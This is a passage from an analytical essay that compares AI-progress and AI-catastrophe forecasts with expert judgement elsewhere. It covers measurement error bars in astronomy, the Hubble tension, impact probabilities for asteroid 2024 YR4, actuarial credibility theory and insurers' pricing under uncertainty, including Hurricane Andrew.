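When Parry and colleagues told participants the trial's results, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

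### Which forecasters have done best

Todd compares how well several groups forecast 18 months of AI progress. In his judgement, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that it would have been accurate to expect the progress leaders predicted for the next six months to take six to 18 months.

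He also scores his own forecasts. In three of his five formal forecasts, the result was within the range he gave, and the other two forecasts were much too low. One reason is that he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether that would last. He also misread how scores rise. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can be a sign that a large one is coming.

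His comparison is informal, and he chose which forecasts to include. He also has a stake in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might well arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He does report his own misses, including a revenue forecast for the end of 2026 that may turn out too high.

A more serious problem is that almost all the forecasts he considers depend on how fast AI improved. When progress is faster than most people expect, the people with the highest forecasts will look most accurate, whether they had good reasons or are always optimistic. If AI had stalled in 2025, the same comparison would have favoured the superforecasters. The tournament's climate questions show that people who expect fast progress aren't always more accurate.

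Company leaders have sometimes predicted AI advances too early. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Elon Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. By then, the best system still failed more than a quarter of the simple computer tasks in OSWorld, such as adding page numbers to a document. Musk's forecast can't be given a Brier score because he gave no probability and did not define intelligence, but it is hard to defend.

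The dates other company leaders predicted have not yet passed. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI that would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that artificial general intelligence might take five to ten years. These leaders used different definitions, and Hassabis's date could be a decade after Musk's, so company leaders' forecasts do not really form a single record.

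### What the record implies for catastrophic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, and none was statistically significant. If people who understand AI better made more accurate short-term forecasts and also saw more danger, the most accurate participants should have given higher estimates of extinction risk. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, but this does not mean that their low estimates of extinction risk must also be wrong.

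A relationship could still exist, because a score based on 38 questions, only a few of them about AI, is a rough measure of skill, and rough measures make real correlations look smaller. But the result doesn't support either side. The AI Digest survey had a similar result for timelines. Participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast its AI research benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected this later.

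The size of the risk also depends on things that test scores don't measure. One way to estimate it is to multiply the chance that very powerful AI will exist by the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic thought there was a 90% chance of very powerful AI by 2100, and a 0.1% chance that it would then cause extinction. Recent progress might raise the first figure to 99%, but the overall risk would rise only from 0.09% to about 0.1%. To reach the estimates of the most worried experts, the sceptic would have to raise the second figure, and a high score in mathematics is weak evidence about whether a system would turn against people or whether they could stop it.

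Faster progress matters much more for estimates that cover only the next few years, since these depend heavily on when very powerful AI arrives. If it arrives sooner, companies and governments will also have less time to prepare.

Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not because they disagree about when it will arrive.

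More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, that will be further evidence that both groups expected AI to develop too slowly. People who agree that such a system exists could still disagree about whether it will kill people.

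## Expert judgement in astronomy

AI forecasters have only a few years of results to learn from. Astronomers have published measurements with stated error limits for more than a century, and later measurements show how reliable those limits were. Like AI forecasters, astronomers also put probabilities on disasters that have not happened, such as a particular asteroid hitting the Earth. Their error limits have often been much too narrow, but there are good reasons to trust their asteroid probabilities.

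### Error ranges on measured quantities

Scientists usually report a measurement as a best value followed by a ± sign and a standard error. If the errors follow a bell curve and the standard error is right, the true value will lie within one standard error of the best value about 68% of the time, and within two about 95% of the time. The standard error therefore shows how confident the scientists are in their value, and later measurements can test whether that confidence was justified.

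In 1972 the statistician W. J. Youden reviewed 15 values for the average distance between the Earth and the Sun, which astronomers had published between 1895 and 1961. Cherry summarises the review for statistics students in *Measurement Error*. Each of the 14 values after the first lay outside the limits that the previous investigator had set. A miss doesn't prove that the older range was wrong, because the new value has errors of its own, but the record looks little better if we compare whole ranges instead of best values. Youden found a similar problem in 24 measurements of the speed of light made over about 30 years. They differed by up to 3.5 km per second, although half of the stated errors were well under 0.5 km per second.

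*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) covers the history of other constants. Henrion and Fischhoff used a "surprise index", the share of new results that fell more than 2.3 old standard errors from the old result. This share should be about 2% if the old errors were well judged and the new measurements are precise. They found that new results often fell outside the old error ranges.

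The largest of these studies, *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity. It divided the difference within each pair by the pair's combined standard error, the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. If one laboratory reports 80 ± 3 and another 100 ± 4, the combined error is 5, and the results differ by four standard errors.

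| Measurements | Pairs differing by more than 2 standard errors | By more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

None of these data come from astronomy, and they measure how often two results disagree rather than how often a later result falls outside an earlier range. They do show that the problem isn't limited to old or careless work. Bailey's findings for most fields were much the same when he left out everything from before 2000.

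He concludes that scientists judge the usual size of their errors fairly well but misjudge how often an error will be enormous. In particle physics, differences of more than five standard errors are about 40,000 times as common as a bell curve implies. Doubling every standard error wouldn't solve this. About 0.4% of pairs differ by more than ten of the original standard errors, so differences of more than five doubled standard errors would still be about 7,000 times as common as a bell curve implies. Anyone who uses a bell curve to put a risk at one in a million is therefore relying on the part of the curve that fits real errors worst.

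### Why more data can make a range less reliable

The usual cause is systematic error, which shifts every reading in the same direction. Averaging many readings tends to cancel random errors, but it does not remove a systematic one.

In one of Youden's examples, physicists in Ottawa measured gravity by timing the fall of a rule in a vacuum. Thirty-two drops of one rule gave an average of 980.6139 cm/s², and 32 drops of another, calibrated just as carefully, gave 980.6124. The scatter among the drops would explain a difference of about 0.0002, but the actual difference was nearly eight times that. The two sets of drops were 16 months apart, so something besides the rule may have changed. A physicist with only one rule and one set of drops would have had no sign of a problem.

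Suppose each reading has a random error of about 10 units, and the instrument also reads 3 units too high without anyone knowing. A scientist calculates a 95% range from the scatter of the readings alone.

| Number of readings | Stated standard error | Chance that the "95%" range contains the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 91% |
| 25 | 2 | 68% |
| 100 | 1 | 15% |
| 400 | 0.5 | Under 0.01% |

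As readings accumulate, the best estimate gets more accurate, but the range around it becomes less likely to contain the true value because it narrows around the wrong number. A larger survey of AI experts has the same weakness if the experts all share a mistake.

Scientists look for systematic errors mainly by checking whether they get the same result at different times or with different equipment. But Bailey points out that these checks seldom reveal an error smaller than the uncertainty the scientists already expect. When they improve the experiment, the random error shrinks, and a systematic error that used to be harmless becomes the main problem. This helps explain why a mature science can keep producing uncertainty ranges that are too narrow.

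Some of the errors are also very hard to imagine beforehand. Physicists at a large electron collider spent years measuring a particle's mass before they learned that current leaking from nearby electric railways was disturbing their magnets. At an American standards laboratory, a ring that held samples in place slipped slowly over 35 years and spoiled several measurements of radioactive decay.

Expectations can hide errors too. The physicist Richard Feynman described how measurements of the electron's charge rose gradually after Robert Millikan's early value, which was too low. Scientists who got a much higher number looked for a reason to reject it, and looked less hard when their number was close to Millikan's. Bailey found that results across physics are more likely to agree if they were published at about the same time, which is consistent with this bias, though shared methods could also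 produce that pattern.

Youden's own complaint was that scientists change almost nothing within a laboratory, while a new laboratory changes everything at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Cherry shows how the Ottawa team could have done better with the same 64 drops, using two rules, two clocks and two air pressures. They would make 16 drops with each of four combinations:

| Drops | Rule | Clock | Pressure |
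|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | A | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | B | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | B | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | A | 2 |

They would compare the rules by setting the first two rows against the last two. Each clock and each pressure appears once on each side, so neither distorts the comparison. The same 64 drops also give a fair comparison of the clocks and of the pressures. The design works only for errors someone has thought of, and nobody would have thought to include railway timetables.

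### The Hubble constant

The Hubble constant is the rate at which the universe is expanding now. Astronomers give it in kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years). A value of 70 means a galaxy 100 megaparsecs away is receding at about 7,000 km per second.

Estimates of the Hubble constant have fallen almost tenfold since the 1920s. In the 1980s, rival teams defended values of 50 and 100 kilometres per second per megaparsec, so at least one team was badly wrong. As late as 1990, the astronomers Allan Sandage and Gustav Tammann reported 52 ± 2. The two main values debated today are both more than seven of those standard errors higher.

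*Hubble tensions* (López-Corredoira, 2022) compared 163 values of the Hubble constant from 1976 to 2019 with their weighted average. Of these, 11.7% were more than three standard errors from the average, compared with the 0.27% expected under a normal distribution. López-Corredoira had to remove 27 values before the rest agreed as well as their stated errors implied, but only six of the 85 values from 2001 to 2019 when he analysed that period alone. Around 2000, astronomers had begun to estimate systematic errors by comparing independent methods, which probably explains some of the improvement. He suspects that recent values also agree because many share data and techniques. *The Hubble Tension Survey* (2023) found that standard errors were still commonly too small between 2012 and 2022.

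The current dispute, known as the Hubble tension, is between two ways of finding the Hubble constant. In the first, called the "distance ladder", astronomers measure nearby distances by geometry, use them to work out the true brightness of certain stars, and use those stars to calibrate exploding stars, which are visible from much further away. An error at any step carries through to the next. In the second, they start from the cosmic microwave background, which is light from the early universe, and calculate how fast the universe should be expanding today if the standard model of cosmology is right.

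Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Distance Network*, combined local measurements of the Hubble constant and got 73.50 ± 0.81 km/s/Mpc. Measurements of the cosmic microwave background give 67.24 ± 0.35. The two figures are 7.1 standard errors apart. If the errors follow a bell curve, chance would produce a gap this large about once in a trillion times.

History suggests much less confidence. In López-Corredoira (2024), in *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars*, the 163 old values serve to convert a stated gap of x standard errors into the gap on a true bell curve that would be equally surprising:

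equivalent gap = 0.83 × x^0.62

The 2019 tension of 4.4 standard errors becomes 2.1, a gap that chance would produce about once in 28 times. Under the same formula, a gap of 7.1 standard errors becomes 2.8, which chance would produce roughly once in 200 times.

This is a reference-class argument, and its weak point is the choice of class. If modern astronomers judge their errors better than those of the 1970s did, the formula corrects too much. López-Corredoira replies that Sandage and Tammann were also experts and just as sure of their work. The warning is fair, but the formula describes single measurements, and several methods now give a high value. Casertano and colleagues found that leaving out either of the two main types of star hardly changed their result. Replacing the exploding stars with methods based on whole galaxies changed it by less than 0.1. These checks could still miss a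 shared error, because the ladder starts from geometric distances in only four galaxies, according to *A Review on Resolving the Hubble Tension via Late-Universe Physics* (2026).

Casertano and colleagues also guarded against some biases. They brought about 40 specialists, including members of competing groups, to a workshop in Bern in March 2025. The group voted on which methods to rely on before calculating anything, and agreed to publish whatever value came out. But not all astronomers accept a high value. A team led by Wendy Freedman used the James Webb Space Telescope to measure the Hubble constant with three types of star and got 69.85, 67.96 and 72.05, all compatible with the value inferred from the microwave background. Adam Riess, who leads a rival team, objects that her sample of stars was unrepresentative.

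A method that doesn't use the ladder could help settle the matter. A massive galaxy can bend the light of a quasar, the very bright core of a more distant galaxy, into several images. The light takes longer on some routes than others, so when the quasar flickers, the images flicker at different times. The delay, together with a model of the galaxy's mass, gives the distances. Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026), in *TDCOSMO 2026*, used 11 such quasars and got 71.1, with a standard error of about 2.4. They kept the result hidden from themselves until 23 September 2026, when they had finished the analysis, and published it unchanged, which protects against the kind of bias Feynman described.

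Their value is about 1.7 standard errors above the microwave figure and 0.9 below the local one, so it is compatible with both. When Birrer and colleagues combined it with results from other methods that don't use the distance ladder, the combined value differed from the microwave figure by 2.7 standard errors. López-Corredoira's formula would reduce that to about 1.5, which is unremarkable.

The question is still open. *The H0 Advent Calendar* (Aarhus Cosmology, 2026) is testing 24 proposed solutions in December 2026, one for each day until Christmas Eve. Either at least one of the error ranges is too narrow or the standard model of cosmology is wrong. The ±0.35 on the microwave figure doesn't cover the second possibility, because it was calculated on the assumption that the model is right. A risk estimate can likewise leave out the chance that the argument behind it is flawed.

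### How astronomers calculate the chance of an impact

Astronomers can be more confident of their model when they predict an asteroid's path. Gravity almost entirely determines the path, and they can calculate its effects years ahead. They are mainly uncertain about exactly where the asteroid is now and how fast it is moving.

To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers photograph it on several nights and measure its position against stars with known positions. Each measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the observations. A computer follows a large sample of these orbits forward to the date when the asteroid will pass the Earth. Over several years, a tiny error in the asteroid's speed makes a large difference to its position along its path, and usually a much smaller difference to its position to either side. The possible positions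 therefore form a long, thin region, almost a line. The chance of an impact is the share of the possible orbits that hit the Earth, with more weight on those that fit the observations best.

Suppose the line is 1,000,000 km long and passes through the Earth, and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so it covers 1.3% of the line, and the chance of an impact is 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and it still passes through the Earth, the chance is 3.2%. (Real calculations also allow for the Earth's gravity, which pulls in some asteroids that would otherwise just miss.)

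The estimate has more than doubled, although the asteroid's course hasn't changed. The shorter line covers 40% of the old one, so there is about a 40% chance that it still includes the Earth and a 60% chance that it misses it and the risk falls to zero. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.4 × 3.2%, or about 1.3%, the same as the original estimate.

Someone whose probabilities are well judged can't expect them to rise or fall on average. An astronomer who gives a probability of 1.3% knows that it may well rise next week, but if she expects it to rise on average, she should already have given a higher figure. Experts on AI can apply the same test to themselves. If they expect, on average, to give a higher chance of catastrophe by 2100 next year than this year, they should already have raised their estimate.

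### Asteroid 2024 YR4

An automated telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to cause severe local damage, and some of its possible orbits would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. In late January 2025 the chance of an impact passed 1%, the threshold at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notifies the world. IAWN's *2024 YR4* dates the notice to 29 January.

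The European Space Agency's (ESA) estimate of the chance of impact peaked at 2.8% on 18 February. NASA's reached 3.1%, the figure in The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4*. ESA (2025) explained at the time that a rise was expected, because the Earth filled a larger part of the shrinking region the asteroid might pass through. ESA's peak was a record for an asteroid wider than 30 metres, just above the 2.7% that astronomers briefly gave the much larger Apophis in 2004.

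The next day, observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the chance of impact. Within a week it was 0.001%, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

The Moon still lay on the line of the asteroid's possible positions. In June, NASA (2025) reported that another observation by the Webb telescope had improved knowledge of the asteroid's future position by nearly 20%, and that the chance of it hitting the Moon had risen from 3.8% to 4.3%. Shortening the line by one fifth would by itself raise the chance from 3.8% to about 4.75%, so we would expect a rise of roughly this size from the geometry.

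The asteroid then became too faint to follow, and most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to see it again. But a team found two brief opportunities for Webb to observe it in February 2026, against stars whose positions were very well known. NASA used these observations to rule out an impact with the Moon. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 km above the surface. In a statement quoted by EarthSky, NASA attributed the change to better knowledge of the asteroid's position, not to a shift in its orbit.

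2024 YR4 will miss Earth, but that doesn't show that the 2.8% estimate of its chance of hitting was too high. A fair test of such estimates would choose in advance when to take each one, such as when an asteroid's estimate first reaches 1%, and check whether about one in a hundred of those asteroids hit. Counting impacts among asteroids whose estimates peaked at about 3% wouldn't work, because the estimate for an asteroid that is going to hit eventually rises to 100%, so that group would include no impacts.

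That test would take hundreds of asteroids, and few large ones ever reach a 1% probability of impact. But astronomers can test the predicted positions behind these probabilities. Whenever they see an asteroid again, they learn whether it is inside the region they predicted. They therefore get constant feedback on the skill their impact estimates depend on, even though large impacts are very rare.

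### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers use two scales to put an impact probability in context, and the Torino scale is the one meant for the public. It rates an object from 0 to 10 based on both the chance of a collision and the damage it would do. Level 0 means no significant danger, and level 1 is a routine discovery. Levels 2 to 4 deserve astronomers' attention, levels 5 to 7 are threatening, and levels 8 to 10 mean a collision is certain.

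The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Apophis had a slightly lower chance of hitting Earth but reached level 4 because it was big enough to devastate a whole region.

The Palermo scale is for specialists. It compares the asteroid with the background risk, which is the chance that any object of at least the same energy will hit the Earth in the meantime:

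Palermo value = log₁₀ [ P / (f × T) ]

P is the chance of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and f is the yearly frequency of impacts with at least as much energy. Astronomers estimate f as 0.03 × E^(−0.8), where E is the impact's energy in megatons of TNT. A value of 0 means the asteroid poses the same risk as the background, +1 means ten times the background risk, and −2 means a hundredth of it.

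If 2024 YR4 would have hit with an energy of 8 megatons, f is about 0.0057 a year, or one impact at least that large every 176 years. The risk peaked in February 2025, 7.8 years before the possible impact in December 2032, and the background risk over that time was about 4.5%. ESA's peak estimate of 2.8% therefore gives a Palermo value of −0.2. Even at its peak, the most worrying asteroid in 20 years was somewhat less likely to hit the Earth than some other object of the same size or larger was over the same period. A week later, its Palermo value was about −3.6.

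A Palermo scale for AI would need a value for f, the background risk, and nobody has one. The reference classes that Freitas Groff considered gave chances of extinction from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Switching the background risk from one end of that range to the other would change the result by 3.2 points, almost as much as 2024 YR4's rating fell when astronomers ruled out the danger.

### Comparing asteroid and AI estimates

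These studies allow only an indirect comparison between astronomers and AI experts, because Youden, Bailey and López-Corredoira examined published measurements, whereas AI experts in surveys estimate the probability of events. Researchers could compare the two groups directly by asking both for ranges on questions in their own fields that will have answers within a year. The questions would have to be about equally hard, since people tend to be more overconfident on hard ones.

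Astronomers agree on the laws that govern an asteroid's motion, so they only have to estimate the numbers that go into them. AI experts disagree about basic principles, such as whether a very capable system will tend to resist control. A warning about AI may also change the outcome, because companies and governments may respond to it, whereas predicting an impact doesn't in itself alter an asteroid's course.

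Astronomers have a population of similar objects to learn from as well. They have tracked thousands of asteroids that pass near the Earth, and craters and past explosions show roughly how often one hits. AI experts have no comparable set of cases. Astronomers still haven't found every asteroid, and ESA's *Will asteroid 2024 YR4 hit the Moon* describes a planned space telescope that would look for those hidden by the Sun's glare. A probability of 0.001% for one known asteroid doesn't include the risk from undiscovered ones.

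New observations of an asteroid usually bear directly on whether it will hit Earth. One night of observations at the Very Large Telescope halved the estimated probability that 2024 YR4 would do so, and a few more nights reduced it almost to zero. Evidence about AI also arrives quickly, but most of it concerns what systems can do, not what would happen after AI became very powerful. AI experts are more like the astronomers who study the Hubble constant, who have excellent data but still disagree about whether the measurements or the theory is wrong. Those astronomers can at least build new instruments to find out.

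Finally, astronomers have an agreed way to turn new data into a new probability, and they publish the result. NASA and ESA calculate the risk separately, and at the peak their estimates for 2024 YR4 differed by only a tenth. They agree partly because they use the same observations and the same physics, so an error in the observations or the physics could mislead both agencies. But this shared basis also means that when the evidence changes, astronomers' estimates move in the same direction and by about the same amount. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptical and concerned forecasters of AI catastrophe were still far apart after eight weeks of discussion.

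## Expert judgement in actuarial work

Actuaries price insurance mainly from records of past losses, because nobody has laws for house fires or car crashes like the laws of motion that astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. Customers make claims every year, so actuaries also find out how good their estimates were.

For each kind of policy, an actuary estimates how often customers will claim and how much an average claim will cost. If 1% of homes have a serious fire each year and the average claim is $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000 per home. *Homeowners Ratemaking Revisited* (Walters and Morin, 1997) quotes the profession's definition of an insurance rate as "an estimate of the expected value of future costs". The insurer adds its expenses and a margin for bad years to the expected loss, and sets aside reserves to pay the claims.

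An insurer with 1,000 homes, each with a 1% chance of a fire claim in a given year, should expect ten claims a year, though anything from four to 16 would be normal. With 100,000 such homes, it should expect 1,000 claims and will usually get between 940 and 1,060. If it gets 1,300, the actuary learns within a year that something was wrong with the estimate. But this works only if the fires are independent. If one wildfire destroys 300 neighbouring homes, the resulting claims should be counted as a single event.

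### Credibility theory

Many customers have records too short to rely on. Suppose a taxi company has averaged 13 accident claims a year over the past five years, while similar companies average ten. It may have worse drivers, or it may have been unlucky. Actuaries combine the two figures with a formula from credibility theory:

estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × wider average

Z = n / (n + k)

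Here n is the number of years in the company's own record. To find k, an actuary divides the typical year-to-year variance of one company's results by the variance of the true averages across companies. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a textbook chapter, calls the first the process variance and the second the variance of the hypothetical means. A large k means that luck explains most of the differences in the records.

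If accidents happen independently at a steady rate of ten a year, the variance from year to year is also 10. If the variance between companies is 0.5, then k, the ratio of the two variances, is 10/0.5 = 20. With five years of records, the weight on the taxi company's own average, Z, is 5/(5 + 20) = 0.2. The company's average is 13 claims a year and the overall average is 10, so the estimate is 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.6 claims a year, and the actuary attributes most of the company's excess to bad luck.

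| Years of own records | Z | Estimate if the company's average stays at 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 12.4 |
| 180 | 0.9 | 12.7 |

If taxi companies differed much more, with a variance of 10 between them, k would be 1. Five years of records would then get a weight of 0.83, and the estimate would be 12.5.

With no records, Z is zero and the estimate is the wider average, which serves as the prior. (The rule of succession is a special case, where a prior with the weight of ten observations has a k of 10.) This is a sensible starting point for a new taxi company, because the wider average comes from real claims at many similar companies. For an AI catastrophe, an expert's opinion or a disputed reference class would take the place of that average. Nobody can calculate k either, since that requires several comparable cases with records of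 their own.

*Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, another textbook chapter, cites a description of credibility theory as a "cornerstone" of actuarial science and notes that several insurance laws and regulations require actuaries to use it. Actuaries therefore have a standard method for deciding how far a short record should change an estimate. AI experts have to decide this for themselves, and they seldom state how much weight they gave the record.

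### Fixed rules against expert judgement

Psychologists use "actuarial judgement" in a different sense, to mean combining information by a fixed rule instead of in one's head. A parole board might give each prisoner points for previous convictions and for a young age at first arrest, and predict that anyone above a certain total will reoffend. Experts may still choose which facts to count, but the rule determines how much each one matters.

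In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared statistical rules with clinicians' predictions. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

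An actuarial rule can outperform an expert partly because it gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while a tired or distracted expert may not. Researchers can also set a rule's weights by checking them against hundreds of past outcomes, which is more than most people can do from memory.

Meehl recognised that a rule can fail when conditions change. He imagined a formula that gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the professor has just broken his leg, anyone sensible will ignore the formula. But in 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to override a rule see too many such exceptions, and so lose much of the benefit of using it.

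Simple rules did well in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but advanced AI could be an exception because it may have no close precedent. The research on rules doesn't show that a formula would estimate catastrophic AI risk better than an expert. Grove and colleagues could compare formulas with experts only because every study had outcomes to check them against. Without outcomes, nobody can properly set a formula's weights either.

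### How insurers price uncertain probabilities

Actuaries sometimes have to price a risk when there are few records or the experts disagree. *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992) tested how they do this by asking North American actuaries to price a one-year warranty on a computer part that would cost $100 to repair. The 469 who replied had been in the profession for an average of almost 14 years.

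The researchers varied the chance that the part would fail (0.1%, 1% or 10%) and whether experts agreed about it. When the experts disagreed, the actuaries received the same best estimate as when the experts agreed. In some versions, the parts would fail independently. In others, a manufacturing flaw meant that if one part failed, they all would.

The table gives the average ratio of expected loss to price. A ratio of 1 means the actuary charged exactly the expected loss, and lower ratios mean higher prices. The figures in brackets are the corresponding prices per dollar of expected loss.

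| | Parts fail independently | Parts all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree | 0.85 ($1.18) | 0.60 ($1.67) |
| Experts disagree | 0.56 ($1.79) | 0.36 ($2.78) |

Actuaries also added proportionally more for rare failures. The average ratio was 0.49 when the chance of failure was 0.1% and 0.72 when it was 10%. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1989) found in earlier experiments that people's dislike of uncertain probabilities weakened as the probability of a loss rose. This dislike was also stronger when people set prices as firms than when they bought insurance as consumers.

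Standard economic theory explains only part of this. Suppose two equally credible experts put a part's chance of failure at 10% and 30%, so the best estimate is 20%. If two parts fail independently, the chance that both fail is 4% when the experts agree on 20%, but 5% (the average of 1% and 9%) when they disagree. A cautious insurer should therefore charge slightly more when they disagree. If the parts always fail together, the chance that both fail is 20% either way, and the disagreement shouldn't affect the price. The actuaries nevertheless charged far more. Six refused to insure at all, and five of these faced the version in which experts disagreed and all the parts would fail together.

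Of the 70 actuaries who explained their answers in notes on their questionnaires, 30 worked out the expected loss and then gave a higher price without saying how they had chosen it. Another 20 charged the expected loss, 15 multiplied it by a factor for risk and five used a formula based on how much losses vary. One actuary added a 20% "hedge". Another added 25% when the experts disagreed and nothing when they agreed. Actuarial theory recommends a margin for uncertainty, but Hogarth and Kunreuther found little guidance in it on how large the margin should be, so actuaries largely rely on their own judgement to set it.

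Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, compared imprecise risk estimates with conflicting ones. They asked 80 people at American insurance companies, about two thirds of them actuaries, to price cover for homes that might suffer $100,000 of damage from fire, flood or a hurricane. Each participant had estimates of the risk from two modelling firms. Either both firms estimated 1%, both gave a range from 0.5% to 2%, or one estimated 0.5% and the other 2%.

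| Estimates from the two firms | Average premium | Median premium |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 1% | $1,281 | $1,000 |
| Both say 0.5% to 2% | $1,596 | $1,500 |
| One says 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,668 | $1,925 |

On average, insurers charged about 25% more for the vague probability and 30% more for the conflicting ones. The difference between these two increases was too small to distinguish from chance. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of very high answers.

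Part of the increase may have come from insurers averaging 0.5% and 2%. That gives 1.25%, or an expected loss of $1,250, which is 25% more than $1,000. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, but they subtracted $1,125 instead of $1,250. With the correct figure, the average margin is about $857 for the vague estimates and $823 for the conflicting ones, compared with $632 when the firms agreed. So the extra charge for uncertainty is probably real, but smaller than the paper implies. The medians also suggest that it is real, since they rose by much more than 25%.

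Participants interpreted disagreement differently depending on the hazard. When the firms agreed about fire, all participants considered both firms competent, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. For hurricanes, disagreement made little difference to perceived competence, and about half the participants found it unusual for two firms to agree on a precise figure. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires and much less on hurricanes, so participants may have seen disagreement as a sign of bad work for fire but as normal for hurricanes. On that view, the wide disagreement over AI catastrophe isn't in itself a sign that the experts are incompetent, and close agreement on an exact figure would be suspicious.

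### Why a higher price may be prudent

An actuary who charges $1,668 to cover a $100,000 loss may think the chance of damage is exactly 1%, so the premium isn't a forecast of a 1.67% chance. Neither experiment could test calibration, because the warranty and the homes were imaginary.

An insurer also has to avoid bankruptcy, and uncertainty about the probability of a claim makes bankruptcy more likely even if the best estimate stays the same. Suppose a company insures 1,000 homes and can afford to pay 20 claims in a year. If each home is known to have a 1% chance of a claim, and the claims are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims is about 0.15%. If the true figure is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the best estimate is still 1%, but the chance of more than 20 claims is about 4%. *Ambiguity and insurance* models an insurer that seeks profit but has to limit its chance of ruin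 across a range of estimates, which can require more capital and higher premiums.

Competition gives insurers another reason to charge more. Suppose three companies estimate the chance of a loss at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%, and the true chance is 1%. Their estimates are right on average. But if each charges its own expected loss, customers will buy from the company that estimated 0.5%, and it will collect half of what it needs to cover its expected claims. This is called the winner's curse. The more uncertain the probability, the larger the margin a company needs to protect itself.

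Actuaries can still be poorly calibrated. A generous margin can hide a bad estimate for years, until losses exceed the estimate and margin combined. It is therefore better to record the two separately, and the same applies to forecasts of AI risk.

### Hurricane Andrew

Actuaries' estimates can also be badly wrong when their records are short. In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew struck Florida just south of Miami and caused $15.5 billion of insured losses. *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998) reports that many weather experts had believed the worst possible American hurricane would cost insurers less than $10 billion, and that most insurers had thought a loss on Andrew's scale unlikely. Andrew alone was enough to disprove the experts' estimate, because they had given it as an upper limit.

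Nine insurance companies became insolvent as a direct result. A state fund existed to pay the customers of failed insurers, but it could raise only about $70 million a year under its usual limit, and unpaid claims exceeded $400 million. The fund had to charge the surviving insurers more, which bankrupted a tenth company. Churney and Ma (2012), of the modelling company AIR Worldwide, put the number of insolvencies at 11.

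The insurers' records were misleading for two reasons. Hurricanes had been unusually scarce in the 1970s and 1980s, after a busy period from the late 1940s to the late 1960s, and people had kept building near the sea. Lecomte and Gahagan report that the insured value of Florida's coastal property rose from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993. The two errors multiply, so if an insurer's records cover a period with half the normal number of storms, when property was worth half as much as today, its estimate of expected losses will be a quarter of what it should be.

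Better evidence was available in weather records, which went back more than a century. Florida had a major hurricane about once every four years between 1900 and 1997. *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992) argued three months after the storm that the damage should have surprised nobody. Andrew was about as intense as Hurricane Hugo, which had hit South Carolina in 1989, but it struck a far more crowded coast.

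Karen Clark had an interest in criticising the older methods because she had founded AIR, which sold computer models of hurricanes. Still, AIR had a good record on Hurricane Andrew. Its models already included Florida hurricanes that would cost more than $40 billion, and within hours of landfall it estimated that Andrew's losses could reach $13 billion. Insurers who relied on their own claims history found the estimate hard to believe.

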